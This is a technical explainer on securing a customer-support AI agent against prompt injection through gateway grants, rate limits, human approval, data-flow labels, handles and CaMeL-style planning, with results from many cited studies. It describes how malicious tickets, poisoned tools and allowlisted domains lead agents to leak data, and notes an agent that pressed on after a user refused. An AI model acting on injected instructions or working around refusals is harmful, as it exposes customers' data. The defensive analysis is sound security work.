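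An attacker can write a ticket that persuades the model to request record 20872, perhaps by claiming that a manager approved the request or that a customer is in danger. The gateway only compares the requested record with its list of grants. The ticket can therefore influence which permitted calls the model makes, but it can't expand the set of permitted calls, however persuasive the text is or however easily the model is misled.

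This depends on how the company creates the grants. The agent must not be able to write its own, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. The details in a grant also have to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. If the gateway took the customer number from the public web form, an attacker could type 20872 and receive a valid grant for a stranger's record.

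The company could require customers to log in before they open a ticket. It could also send every reply to the email address already on the customer's record. If an attacker then pretended to be customer 20872, the real customer 20872 would get an unwanted email, but the attacker would not receive it.

The same problem affects software that works out permissions from the text of a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this approach makes very narrow permissions practical, because software can already read an agent's task. It also points out that nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable the agent. Basing permissions on the task works well when an employee writes it, but at the support company the attacker may have written it.

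### Tools, arguments, credentials and rates

**Hidden tools.** A gateway can list only the tools a task needs when it tells the model what is available. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defences on 76 tasks from AgentDojo. In one defence, a model chose the relevant tools from the user's request before the agent started work, so injected text couldn't affect the choice. The attack success rate was 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as without a defence (67.1%). A classifier that looked for injections had a similar attack success rate, 7.9%, but the agent completed only 42.1% of tasks with it.

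Hiding tools can't stop an attack that uses only the tools the task needs. The malicious ticket is such an attack, because it uses customer lookup and email, and the agent needs both to answer legitimate tickets. Hiding the deletion tool would protect the tickets but not the customers' records.

A gateway can allow a tool only with certain arguments, such as one customer number or one email address. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed payments only to payees on a list. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80% in a very small test. Both models resisted the attacks well enough that none succeeded even without the gateway, so the list had no measurable benefit in this test.

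**Per-task credentials.** The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For each ticket, the gateway could obtain a key that opens only that customer's record and discard it when the ticket closes. Anyone who stole the key could open only that record, and only for a few minutes. The database would also reject requests for other records, even if a bug in the gateway let them through. But many systems can't issue such narrow keys, so the gateway has to hold a broad key and is the only barrier to the other records.

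A rate limit should count whatever the company wants to protect. Suppose an agent can send any message to any address. Without a limit, a hijacked agent sending five messages a second could send phishing emails to all 40,000 customers in a little over two hours. With a limit of 20 messages an hour, it would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, and someone would probably notice. The same limit does almost nothing to protect the customer records, because a single email can carry all 40,000. To protect those, the gateway has to limit the number of records.

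### A policy for the support agent

The support company can combine these controls in a short policy:

```
when the ticket system assigns ticket T to the agent,
create these grants, valid until T closes or for 30 minutes:

    lookup_customer:  read the record of T's sender
    search_notes:     read notes marked "product faults"
    send_reply:       write to the address on that record
                      (with an attachment: needs approval)
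    update_ticket:    read or update T

for each call the agent makes:

    if no active grant matches the call:            refuse
    if it is the 21st message within an hour:       refuse
    if the grant needs approval:                    ask a person
    otherwise:                                      allow
```

The policy doesn't mention deletion, so the gateway refuses it. Whoever wrote the policy didn't have to identify deletion as a danger or predict which tools the ticket system's developer may add later.

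The policy makes the agent's blast radius much smaller:

| Tool | With the broad credential | With the policy | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup | 40,000 records | 1 record | The agent can misread or misstate that record |
| Internal notes | Every note | Notes on product faults | The agent can quote them in a reply |
| Email | Any message to any address | Replies to the ticket's sender, 20 an hour | A false or abusive reply in the company's name |
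| Ticket system | Reading, changing or deleting every ticket | Reading or updating one ticket | A false entry, or a complaint wrongly closed |

The number of records at risk from one hijacked ticket falls from 40,000 to one. Most attackers wouldn't obtain even that record, because the reply goes to the customer it describes. An attacker who is a customer would receive only their own data.

The notes are now the most valuable thing an attacker can reach. If an employee has put another customer's details in a note marked "product faults", the agent can send those details out in an ordinary reply. The policy controls who receives the reply but doesn't check what it contains, which needs a different kind of rule.

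False replies may also cost the company money. A hijacked agent could promise a refund that the company might have to honour. Limits on records or recipients don't prevent this, because writing to the customer is the agent's job.

The host should also start a new conversation for each ticket. Once a ticket's grants have expired or been revoked, the agent can't use them to read anything more, but in a shared conversation the text it has already read stays in the model's prompt. The agent could then include one customer's data in a reply to the next customer.

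An attacker could use up the message limit by submitting 20 junk tickets an hour, leaving honest customers without replies. Adding a limit for each sender would make this harder, though an attacker with many accounts could get around it. The company also has to set the overall limit above the number of messages it sends in its busiest normal hour.

### Eighteen scripted violations

Ting Liu tested whether such rules work when the agent is already doing what the attacker wants. A script, with no language model involved, attempted 18 forbidden operations, including using someone else's permissions, writing without a grant and reusing an old approval. The test also included 25 legitimate workflows that were supposed to succeed.

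| Controls | Violations that succeeded (of 18) | Legitimate workflows completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 | 25 |
| Connection checks, with every approval request accepted | 11 | 24 |
| The same, with suspicious tool descriptions blocked | 9 | 23 |
| The same, with suspicious content blocked | 9 | 22 |
| The same, with every high-risk approval request declined | 3 | 14 |
| Gateway access list | 0 | 25 |
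| HCP | 0 | 25 |

The connection checks in the second row included ownership, protocol version and matching headers. Ting Liu developed HCP, which makes the same access decisions as the gateway list, but in one central program that also tracks tasks and data.

Turning on either the description filter or the content filter stopped two more violations and blocked one or two more legitimate workflows. The access list stopped every violation and blocked no legitimate workflows, partly because the gateway had been given exactly the right grants. Ting Liu also designed the violations around the properties that the list enforces. The perfect score therefore shows that the checks work as intended, as a software test would, but it is little evidence of how many real attacks they would stop.

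Removing grant matching from HCP let six of the 18 violations succeed, more than removing any other single check. Removing some of the other checks made no difference in the 18 cases because a later check caught the same violation, but extra tests showed that most of the removed checks also had a purpose.

Ting Liu wrote both HCP and the gateway list, so the two may share mistakes that an independent developer would have avoided. The tie at least doesn't favor HCP, because it suggests that a company can get the same protection from an ordinary gateway as from a new kind of system, if the gateway makes all the same checks.

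### Live models and lost tasks

Ting Liu then gave 24 AgentDojo tasks to two live models, GPT-6.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without access rules, DeepSeek carried out the attacker's goal in four sessions. It transferred money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. With the gateway list on, DeepSeek made seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them all.

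Seven is a small number, but the result doesn't depend on chance as a classifier's would, because the gateway had grants only for the changes the user's task required. The attacker's transfer was not among them, so the gateway had to refuse it.

GPT-6.1 read the injected text in 141 of 144 sessions and never attempted the attacker's goal, so the gateway had no attack to block. With no attack under way, GPT-6.1 completed 19 of the 24 tasks without access rules and 16 with the gateway list. The three-task difference could be chance, but given what the controls refused, it is plausible that the list reduced the number of tasks completed.

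Across both models, the gateway list and HCP together refused 40 calls that did not serve the attacker. Of these, 38 differed from the expected call in one detail: the date or time in 15 cases, a channel name in ten, a title in eight, and a city with its postal code in five. The other two used a tool the grants didn't cover. In 13 sessions, the agent failed at a task it had completed in the matching session without access rules.

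In a follow-up with 24 new tasks and three other models, the gateway list reduced task completion by a similar amount. With no attack, the agents completed 68 of 69 sessions without access rules and 60 of 68 with the gateway list. The attacker could revise each attack once, but none of the three models attempted the attacker's goal, so this experiment measured only the reduction in completed sessions.

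Ting Liu argues that few of the refusals were pedantic. Of 241 refused writes in the two experiments, 219 differed in substance from the expected action, 15 used a tool that the expected solution didn't, and one was clearly equivalent. Accepting other date formats, city names or capitalisation would not have changed any decision. But each write was compared with one expected solution, and the user might have accepted others. Calling a meeting "Budget" instead of "Budget review" counts as a difference in substance, though most users wouldn't care.

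The most important detail for anyone applying these results is that Ting Liu took the grants from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the correct actions for each task. A company has no such list, because if it already knew every action a task required, it could write an ordinary program instead of using an agent. The grants also allowed every read-only tool, so the experiment did not test the main limit in the support agent's policy, which cuts the number of records the agent can read from 40,000 to one.

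The median tool call took 0.39 milliseconds with or without the gateway list, while GPT-6.1 took 4.6 seconds for each response, so speed is no reason to avoid using the list.

### Writing grants without an answer key

Several other experiments also use the answer key. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), an operating-system kernel refuses any function the agent has no permission to call. The paper takes these permissions from the same reference solutions and describes them as "what a careful author would grant". That may be fair for simple tasks, but a careful author doesn't know in advance what an agent will find in an inbox.

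*NOMOS* (2026) is closer to what a company could do. It turns written policies into rules that a gate applies to each tool call. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against one undefended model and 44.1% against another. With the rules on, none of the malicious changes that the benchmark counts as successful attacks went through. In the other three groups of tasks, only three did. In one of these, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid. These counts exclude some harm. Injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, and one model carried out deletions for the attacker in nine cases.

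*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested access rules without relying on the model's judgement. After the agent's first legitimate call, the researchers inserted the attacker's call directly, as if the model had been completely hijacked. Of 609 such attacks, 18 (about 3%) succeeded despite the access rules. This result is a better guide to how much damage a hijacked agent could do than tests with a live model, because a better model can't improve it.

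A company could also have a model write the access grants, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites evidence that leading models withhold access that a task needs and give access that it doesn't. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built an MCP proxy in which a model sorts tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the proxy let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

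How hard it is to write an access policy depends mostly on how varied the agent's work is. The support agent has four tools and does the same job all day, so an administrator can write its policy by hand in an afternoon and correct it when it blocks legitimate tickets. A personal assistant might book a flight in the morning and reorganise a shared folder after lunch. Nobody can write narrow permissions for such varied work in advance, and broad permissions allow most of what an attacker would want.

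### Asking a person

Besides allowing or denying a call, a gateway can ask a person to decide, which can keep strict rules from blocking legitimate actions. When the known-payee list blocked a legitimate first payment, the gateway could have held the payment and asked the account's owner. Approval is useful for actions that are sometimes right but that no fixed rule can judge.

In Ting Liu's design, approval is an extra condition and can't replace a missing grant. If the agent has no grant for record 20872, the gateway refuses the lookup without asking anyone, so a tired employee can't approve it by mistake. Each approval covers one exact request from one caller, can be used only once, and expires. The gateway checks the grants again before it runs the call, in case someone has revoked them.

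The table shows that when a reviewer declined every high-risk request, three of the 18 violations still succeeded because they never triggered a request for approval, and only 14 of the 25 legitimate workflows finished. Approving every request let 11 violations through and allowed 24 workflows to finish. A good reviewer would do better than both, but has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

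### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer will find it difficult to catch a harmful request that looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and tool are right and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

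The researchers had 80 volunteers review agents' requests through one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
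| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, though people took about twice as long to decide. The benefit of the summary is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens (7.9 percentage points) included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. If an attacker could make three such requests and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 56%.

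These figures may be optimistic, since half the requests were harmful and the volunteers had only 12 to consider. Most products also show users much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval request is a raw command on a single line.

An MCP gateway could show only part of the third screen. It has the tool call's arguments and its own record of earlier calls, but the user's original limits are in the host. For the support agent, the gateway could still show the attachment, the recipient, and which records and notes the agent had read for that ticket.

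### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the same agent presents, so they do seem to read some of what they are asked to approve.

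Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Real developers may refuse more often because they work on their own projects and have more to lose, but that difference doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily.

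Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement doesn't report how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands, so the comparison is incomplete. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites one outside test in which Anthropic's reviewer missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

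Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information for a sensible decision. In the GitHub demonstration, the application asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

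Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. Under a deny-by-default rule, that approach would also need permission.

### Choosing what to ask about

Letting people write their own rules may not reduce the number of decisions they have to make. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action and let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked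 about under those rules.

In a third group, a model decided which actions to refer to a person. It correctly referred all seven, and the participants approved 46% of them. A good automated reviewer therefore loses much of its value if a person can approve whatever it flags. However, the test involved no attacks on the assistant and no real money. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, so some approvals may not have been mistakes.

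The support company should allow or deny as many tool calls as it can without asking for approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring it for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network.

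Review time is another reason to ask rarely. Suppose the agent handles 160 tickets in an eight-hour day, with five tool calls each. If a person had to approve all 800 calls at 33 seconds each, the median with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the reviews would take more than seven hours, most of one employee's workday. Under the policy above, only replies with attachments need approval. If there are five a day, reviewing them at the same speed takes less than three minutes, so the reviewer has time to open each file.

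## Stopping data from leaving through permitted calls

An attacker can still steal data under the support agent's policy. If a note on product faults contains another customer's name and phone number, a malicious ticket could get the agent to copy them into its reply. The gateway would allow both the search and the reply because the policy has a grant for each.

Neither grant depends on where the reply's text came from. To stop the leak, the gateway needs data-flow controls, which are rules that limit where data may go based on its source.

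### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only if they never combine all three. When researchers find such a leak in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data gets out. No vendor can do that for a combination that a user has put together, and MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

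Model Context Protocol also treats the risk as belonging to the whole session. The danger of a tool that searches email, for example, depends on what else the agent can do. An MCP gateway that carries all the agent's tool calls could detect when a session has all three capabilities, provided someone has labelled the tools correctly. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for standard trust and sensitivity labels.

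Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates externally.

If a job needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. Property C is broader than Willison's "way to send data out" because it also includes actions such as deleting a file.

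The support agent has all three properties, and removing any of them would make it less useful. Without A, it couldn't read tickets. Without B, it could answer only from public help pages, which is enough for a forgotten password but not for a double charge. Without C, it could only draft replies for an employee to send. Checking 160 replies a day would take about an hour and a half at the pace of the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study. Those reviewers still approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

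Meta also considers C removed if the agent can send data only to trusted recipients. The support agent's policy already limits replies to the address on the customer's record, which keeps data away from strangers. But a customer who attacks the company both writes the ticket and receives the reply, so the limit doesn't remove C in that case.

An agent can also exchange one property for another during a session. For example, a research assistant could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal documents, so it can't send their contents out. Any text injected during browsing would still be in the prompt, however, and could make the assistant's report wrong. Meta says the rule doesn't cover such lower-stakes harm and suits some jobs poorly, such as background work where nobody is available to approve anything.

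Having a person approve outgoing messages is also only a partial fix. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. A person can stop the draft, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send.

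### Lists of permitted destinations

Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest of the three to close without making an agent much less useful. An outbound allow-list blocks every destination that isn't on it. Like an access grant, it works the same way however the attacker words the instruction.

ChatGPT has an optional setting built on this idea. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes it as a limit on outbound network requests that disables or restricts some useful features. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, web browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Willison (2026) approves of the design but points out that injected instructions can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file. Those instructions can distort the answer even if they can't send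 data to the attacker.

An allowlist can fail when an attacker can get data out through a permitted destination. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could retrieve files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, through a domain on its default allowlist. In 2025, researchers received customer data from Salesforce's Agentforce at a domain whose registration had expired but which Salesforce still trusted. Salesforce corrected the list and added another check on links.

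The support company should list exact recipients where it can, because the domain of a large service may cover millions of accounts, including the attacker's. If it allowed every address at a popular email provider, almost anyone could receive the data. It should also review the list regularly, because domains change owners.

Even a perfect list wouldn't protect the note with the phone number, because the customer who opened the ticket is a permitted recipient.

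### Refusing to send after a sensitive read

A session rule can connect the two calls by having the gateway refuse external messages for the rest of the session once the agent has read something sensitive. Model Context Protocol suggests a rule of this kind, which blocks tools that reach outside systems after a session has accessed private data. The gateway only has to store one fact per ticket, but it also needs a reliable way to tell which calls belong to which ticket.

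The simplest version of the rule would be useless for the support agent. The agent reads the customer's record at the start of every ticket, so the gateway would block every reply. The company could exempt that record and apply the rule only to internal notes. The agent could then answer tickets that don't require reading a note, but an employee would have to answer the others, even when the note contained nothing private.

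The rule is blunt because it treats everything the agent writes after reading sensitive data as sensitive. A more precise control would record where each piece of data may be sent and check this whenever the agent sends something.

### Labels that travel with data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public industry figures, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but the salaries end up in an outgoing message. The paper calls this permission laundering. Its MCP proxy, also named ChainCaps, stops this without changes to the agent or the tool servers.

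The proxy gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines several inputs, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them allow:

**budget of the result = tool's limit ∩ budget of input 1 ∩ budget of input 2 ∩ …**

The symbol ∩ means "the destinations in both sets". Applied to the support company, the rule would work like this, assuming the drafting tool adds no limit of its own:

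| Text | Where it may go |
|---|---|
| Record of customer 20871 | Customer 20871, staff |
| Note that staff have cleared for customers | Any customer, staff |
| Restricted note | Staff |
| Draft based on the record and the cleared note | Customer 20871, staff |
| Draft based on the record and the restricted note | Staff |

The agent can send the first draft to customer 20871 but not the second. Each step can only remove permitted destinations, so no sequence of tools can add one that a source did not allow. Jiang and colleagues prove this formally, assuming the labels are correct and the proxy can detect the data moving. An authorised exception requires a signed token that works once, for one specific request.

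A simple label such as "confidential" can't express these rules, because the customer's record may go to one customer and not to another. Ten possible destinations allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of permissions. A system with one label per item would need a separate label for each set, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

The proxy can't tell which part of the prompt the model used when it wrote an argument. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole prompt and shrinks it whenever new data enters. After the agent reads a restricted note, only staff can receive anything the agent writes, even a reply unrelated to the note. In practice, this is close to the session rule. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly intervened in 45% of cases, or 20% when it reset the budget between tasks.

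The main test had 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, each of which ran three times per model with and without the proxy:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
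| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |

All the models completed every harmless task without the proxy. The attacks that still worked mostly relied on scripts or command lines, whose effects the proxy can't fully observe. The support agent has neither, so its results might be better.

These are the developers' own figures, from tasks that concentrate on the problem ChainCaps addresses. They depend heavily on the manifests, the files in which someone lists what each tool reads, where it can send data and what its results may be used for. In a separate test, manifests written by experts stopped every attack and those written with a checklist stopped 90.9%, and neither kind blocked any harmless work. Naive manifests stopped only 27.3% of attacks and let the agent finish only half the harmless tasks.

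The support company could probably write good manifests for its four tools, but an employee who connects a new server every week is unlikely to do the same for each one.

### Moving data that the model can't read

If the model reads the data, the proxy can only estimate what influenced the model. Opaque handles avoid this problem by keeping the data out of the model's context. When the agent requests a sensitive document, the gateway stores the contents and returns only an identifier, such as `document_58`. The agent can include the identifier in another call, and the gateway replaces it with the document after checking that the destination is allowed to receive it.

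Passing a handle instead of the contents works when a customer wants a copy of an invoice. The agent finds the invoice and passes its handle to the email tool without reading it. An injected instruction can't make the agent quote the invoice in another message, and instructions hidden in the invoice can't reach the model. But if the customer asks why this month's bill is higher than last month's, the agent needs the contents of both invoices.

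*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around part of this limit, which it credits to Willison. A model with tools delegates reading to a second model that has none. The second model might extract an email address from a document and store it under a name. The first model can use that name in a call but can't see the address, which ordinary software inserts when the call runs.

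### Ting Liu's tests on real servers

Ting Liu tested handles alongside the grants described in the previous section, first on a scripted example involving personal data. The agent had permission to write to a destination that did not accept such data. When the agent passed the data by handle, both the gateway's access list and Liu's system, HCP, blocked the write. When it read the same text and pasted it into an ordinary argument, both allowed the write, because the check applied to the handle and not to the text.

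Liu then added sealed reads, which return sensitive data only as a handle. The agent could no longer copy the text itself, and if it pasted the handle as ordinary text, the recipient got only the handle. The rule also blocked a legitimate request to display the data to someone with permission to read it.

The larger experiment used real MCP servers on an isolated network, including Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a browser. It covered 132 combinations of workflows and controls. A script made every call, with no language model involved. These are the main results:

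| Workflow | Per-call grants | Session budget | Handles or sealed reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an internal note to a permitted file | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Copy a secret to a destination allowed for other data | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
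| Send a secret that the agent already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The results with per-call grants confirmed the gap in the support agent's policy, as sensitive text went out as an ordinary argument to a destination the agent was allowed to use. The session budget stopped this by refusing every external send after a sensitive read, whatever the message contained, so it also refused the unrelated note. The unmodified ChainCaps server gave the same results as the session budget in every workflow it could run.

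Handles blocked the leak and let the unrelated work continue. They didn't help when the agent already had the secret in readable form, which can happen when an employee attaches a file containing it to the conversation. None of the controls helped when the label was missing or wrong.

That failure matters because people have to assign the labels. Suppose 60 of the company's 2,000 notes on product faults contain another customer's details. Without labels, one malicious ticket could expose all 60. If staff label those notes but miss one in 20, the ticket could still expose three. Searching the notes for phone numbers and email addresses could find some of the notes they missed.

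HCP and the gateway list again gave identical results when they used the same kind of handle, and handles on the gateway list added at most 0.17 milliseconds to the median time to copy a file. A script can't show how many real tasks a model can finish without reading the data, which is the harder question. For the support agent, I expect sealed reads to work well for invoices and attachments but badly for notes, which are meant to help the agent write an answer.

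### Planning before reading any untrusted text

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, restricts what untrusted text can influence from the start. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no emails, web pages or other tool results. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make and what to do with their results.
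2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer as a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the security policy.

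Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in some messages and tell him about a meeting. The program reads the messages, has the quarantined model extract the address, and emails the meeting details to it. An injected instruction can't add a step that forwards the user's files, because the program was complete before the agent read anything. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels show that the address came from an untrusted message, so a policy can block its use.

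The support agent doesn't fit this design neatly, because its task comes from the ticket, and the ticket is untrusted. But its work hardly varies, so the company could write the program itself:

```
customer = lookup_customer(account that opened the ticket)
topic    = quarantined_model("which product is this about?", ticket)
notes    = search_notes(topic)
reply    = quarantined_model("draft an answer", ticket, customer, notes)
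send_reply(customer.address, reply)
```

Because the program is fixed, a malicious ticket can affect the search and the wording of the reply, but it can't add a second customer lookup or change the recipient. It can still get the phone number from the note into the reply. Only the labels can stop that, by marking the note as readable by staff alone, and the company has to decide which notes customers may see.

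An MCP gateway can't provide all of this by itself, because it receives calls after the model has chosen them, whereas CaMeL changes how the agent chooses them. To use CaMeL, the company would have to rebuild the host around two models and an interpreter. It would also need to document the format of every tool's results, because the privileged model has to write code that handles them before it has seen any.

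Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software follows every path through the program and looks for violations of rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If it finds a violation, it returns the path to the privileged model, which can try again. This catches some mistakes before the agent has sent or changed anything. The check simplifies loops and may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values can only be checked when the program runs.

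### CaMeL on newer models

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the protection but find a larger loss of task performance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 harmless industrial tasks, running CaMeL in every agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to cope better with having to plan in advance, but a 13-point loss is still large for a company that uses agents to answer tickets.

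The researchers also found a weakness that appears only when agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained an injected instruction, which the first two agents handled as data, but the coordinator then included it in its request to the messaging agent. Although each agent followed CaMeL's rules, the messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

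Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool result, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
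|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL exploited the weakness between agents. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

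GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it less useful and no safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in other tests. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on the model's resistance, which makes it more valuable where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

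The experiments ran without data-flow policies, so they tested whether injected text could change the agents' actions, not whether labels could stop a leak through a planned call. They are therefore weak evidence about the note with the phone number.

### Misled agents that leaked nothing

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deceiving a model from stealing data. It examines WebMCP, a protocol that lets websites offer tools to agents in a browser. The paper assumes that an attacker controls a third-party script on a web page, such as an advertising component. The script can replace the site's tools or add a malicious one that looks like a normal part of the task. Across five types of attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average success rate ranged from 36% to 100%.

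The researchers then added two defences. One tied each tool's name to the website that registered it and rejected any tool with the same name from elsewhere. The other intercepted calls to third-party tools and restricted which fields the agent could fill in. All five attacks' success rates fell to 0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The agents still called the target tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

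The defences reduced the harm from a fooled model, at least against these attacks, which did not adapt to the defences. The models were no harder to fool. The test covered only four tasks, and the researchers enforced the rules in their own test software, not in a real browser.

An MCP gateway could restrict fields in the same way. If the support company's translation tool needs only the text and a target language, the gateway can reject a call that also includes a customer record in a "context" field. It has to allow the text field, so a hijacked agent could still put the record there. To stop that, the gateway would need to know where the text came from.

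## Audit logs, detection and response

When the gateway refuses the lookup of record 20872 triggered by the malicious ticket, the attack fails, but the attacker can open another ticket a minute later. Unless the gateway logs the refusal, nobody at the support company will know that anyone tried.

### What a record should contain

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the task behind the call, the rule the gateway applied and whether anyone approved the call. The record of the refused lookup could look like this:

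```
time:             2026-12-03 14:22:09 UTC
task:             ticket-58113
call:             4
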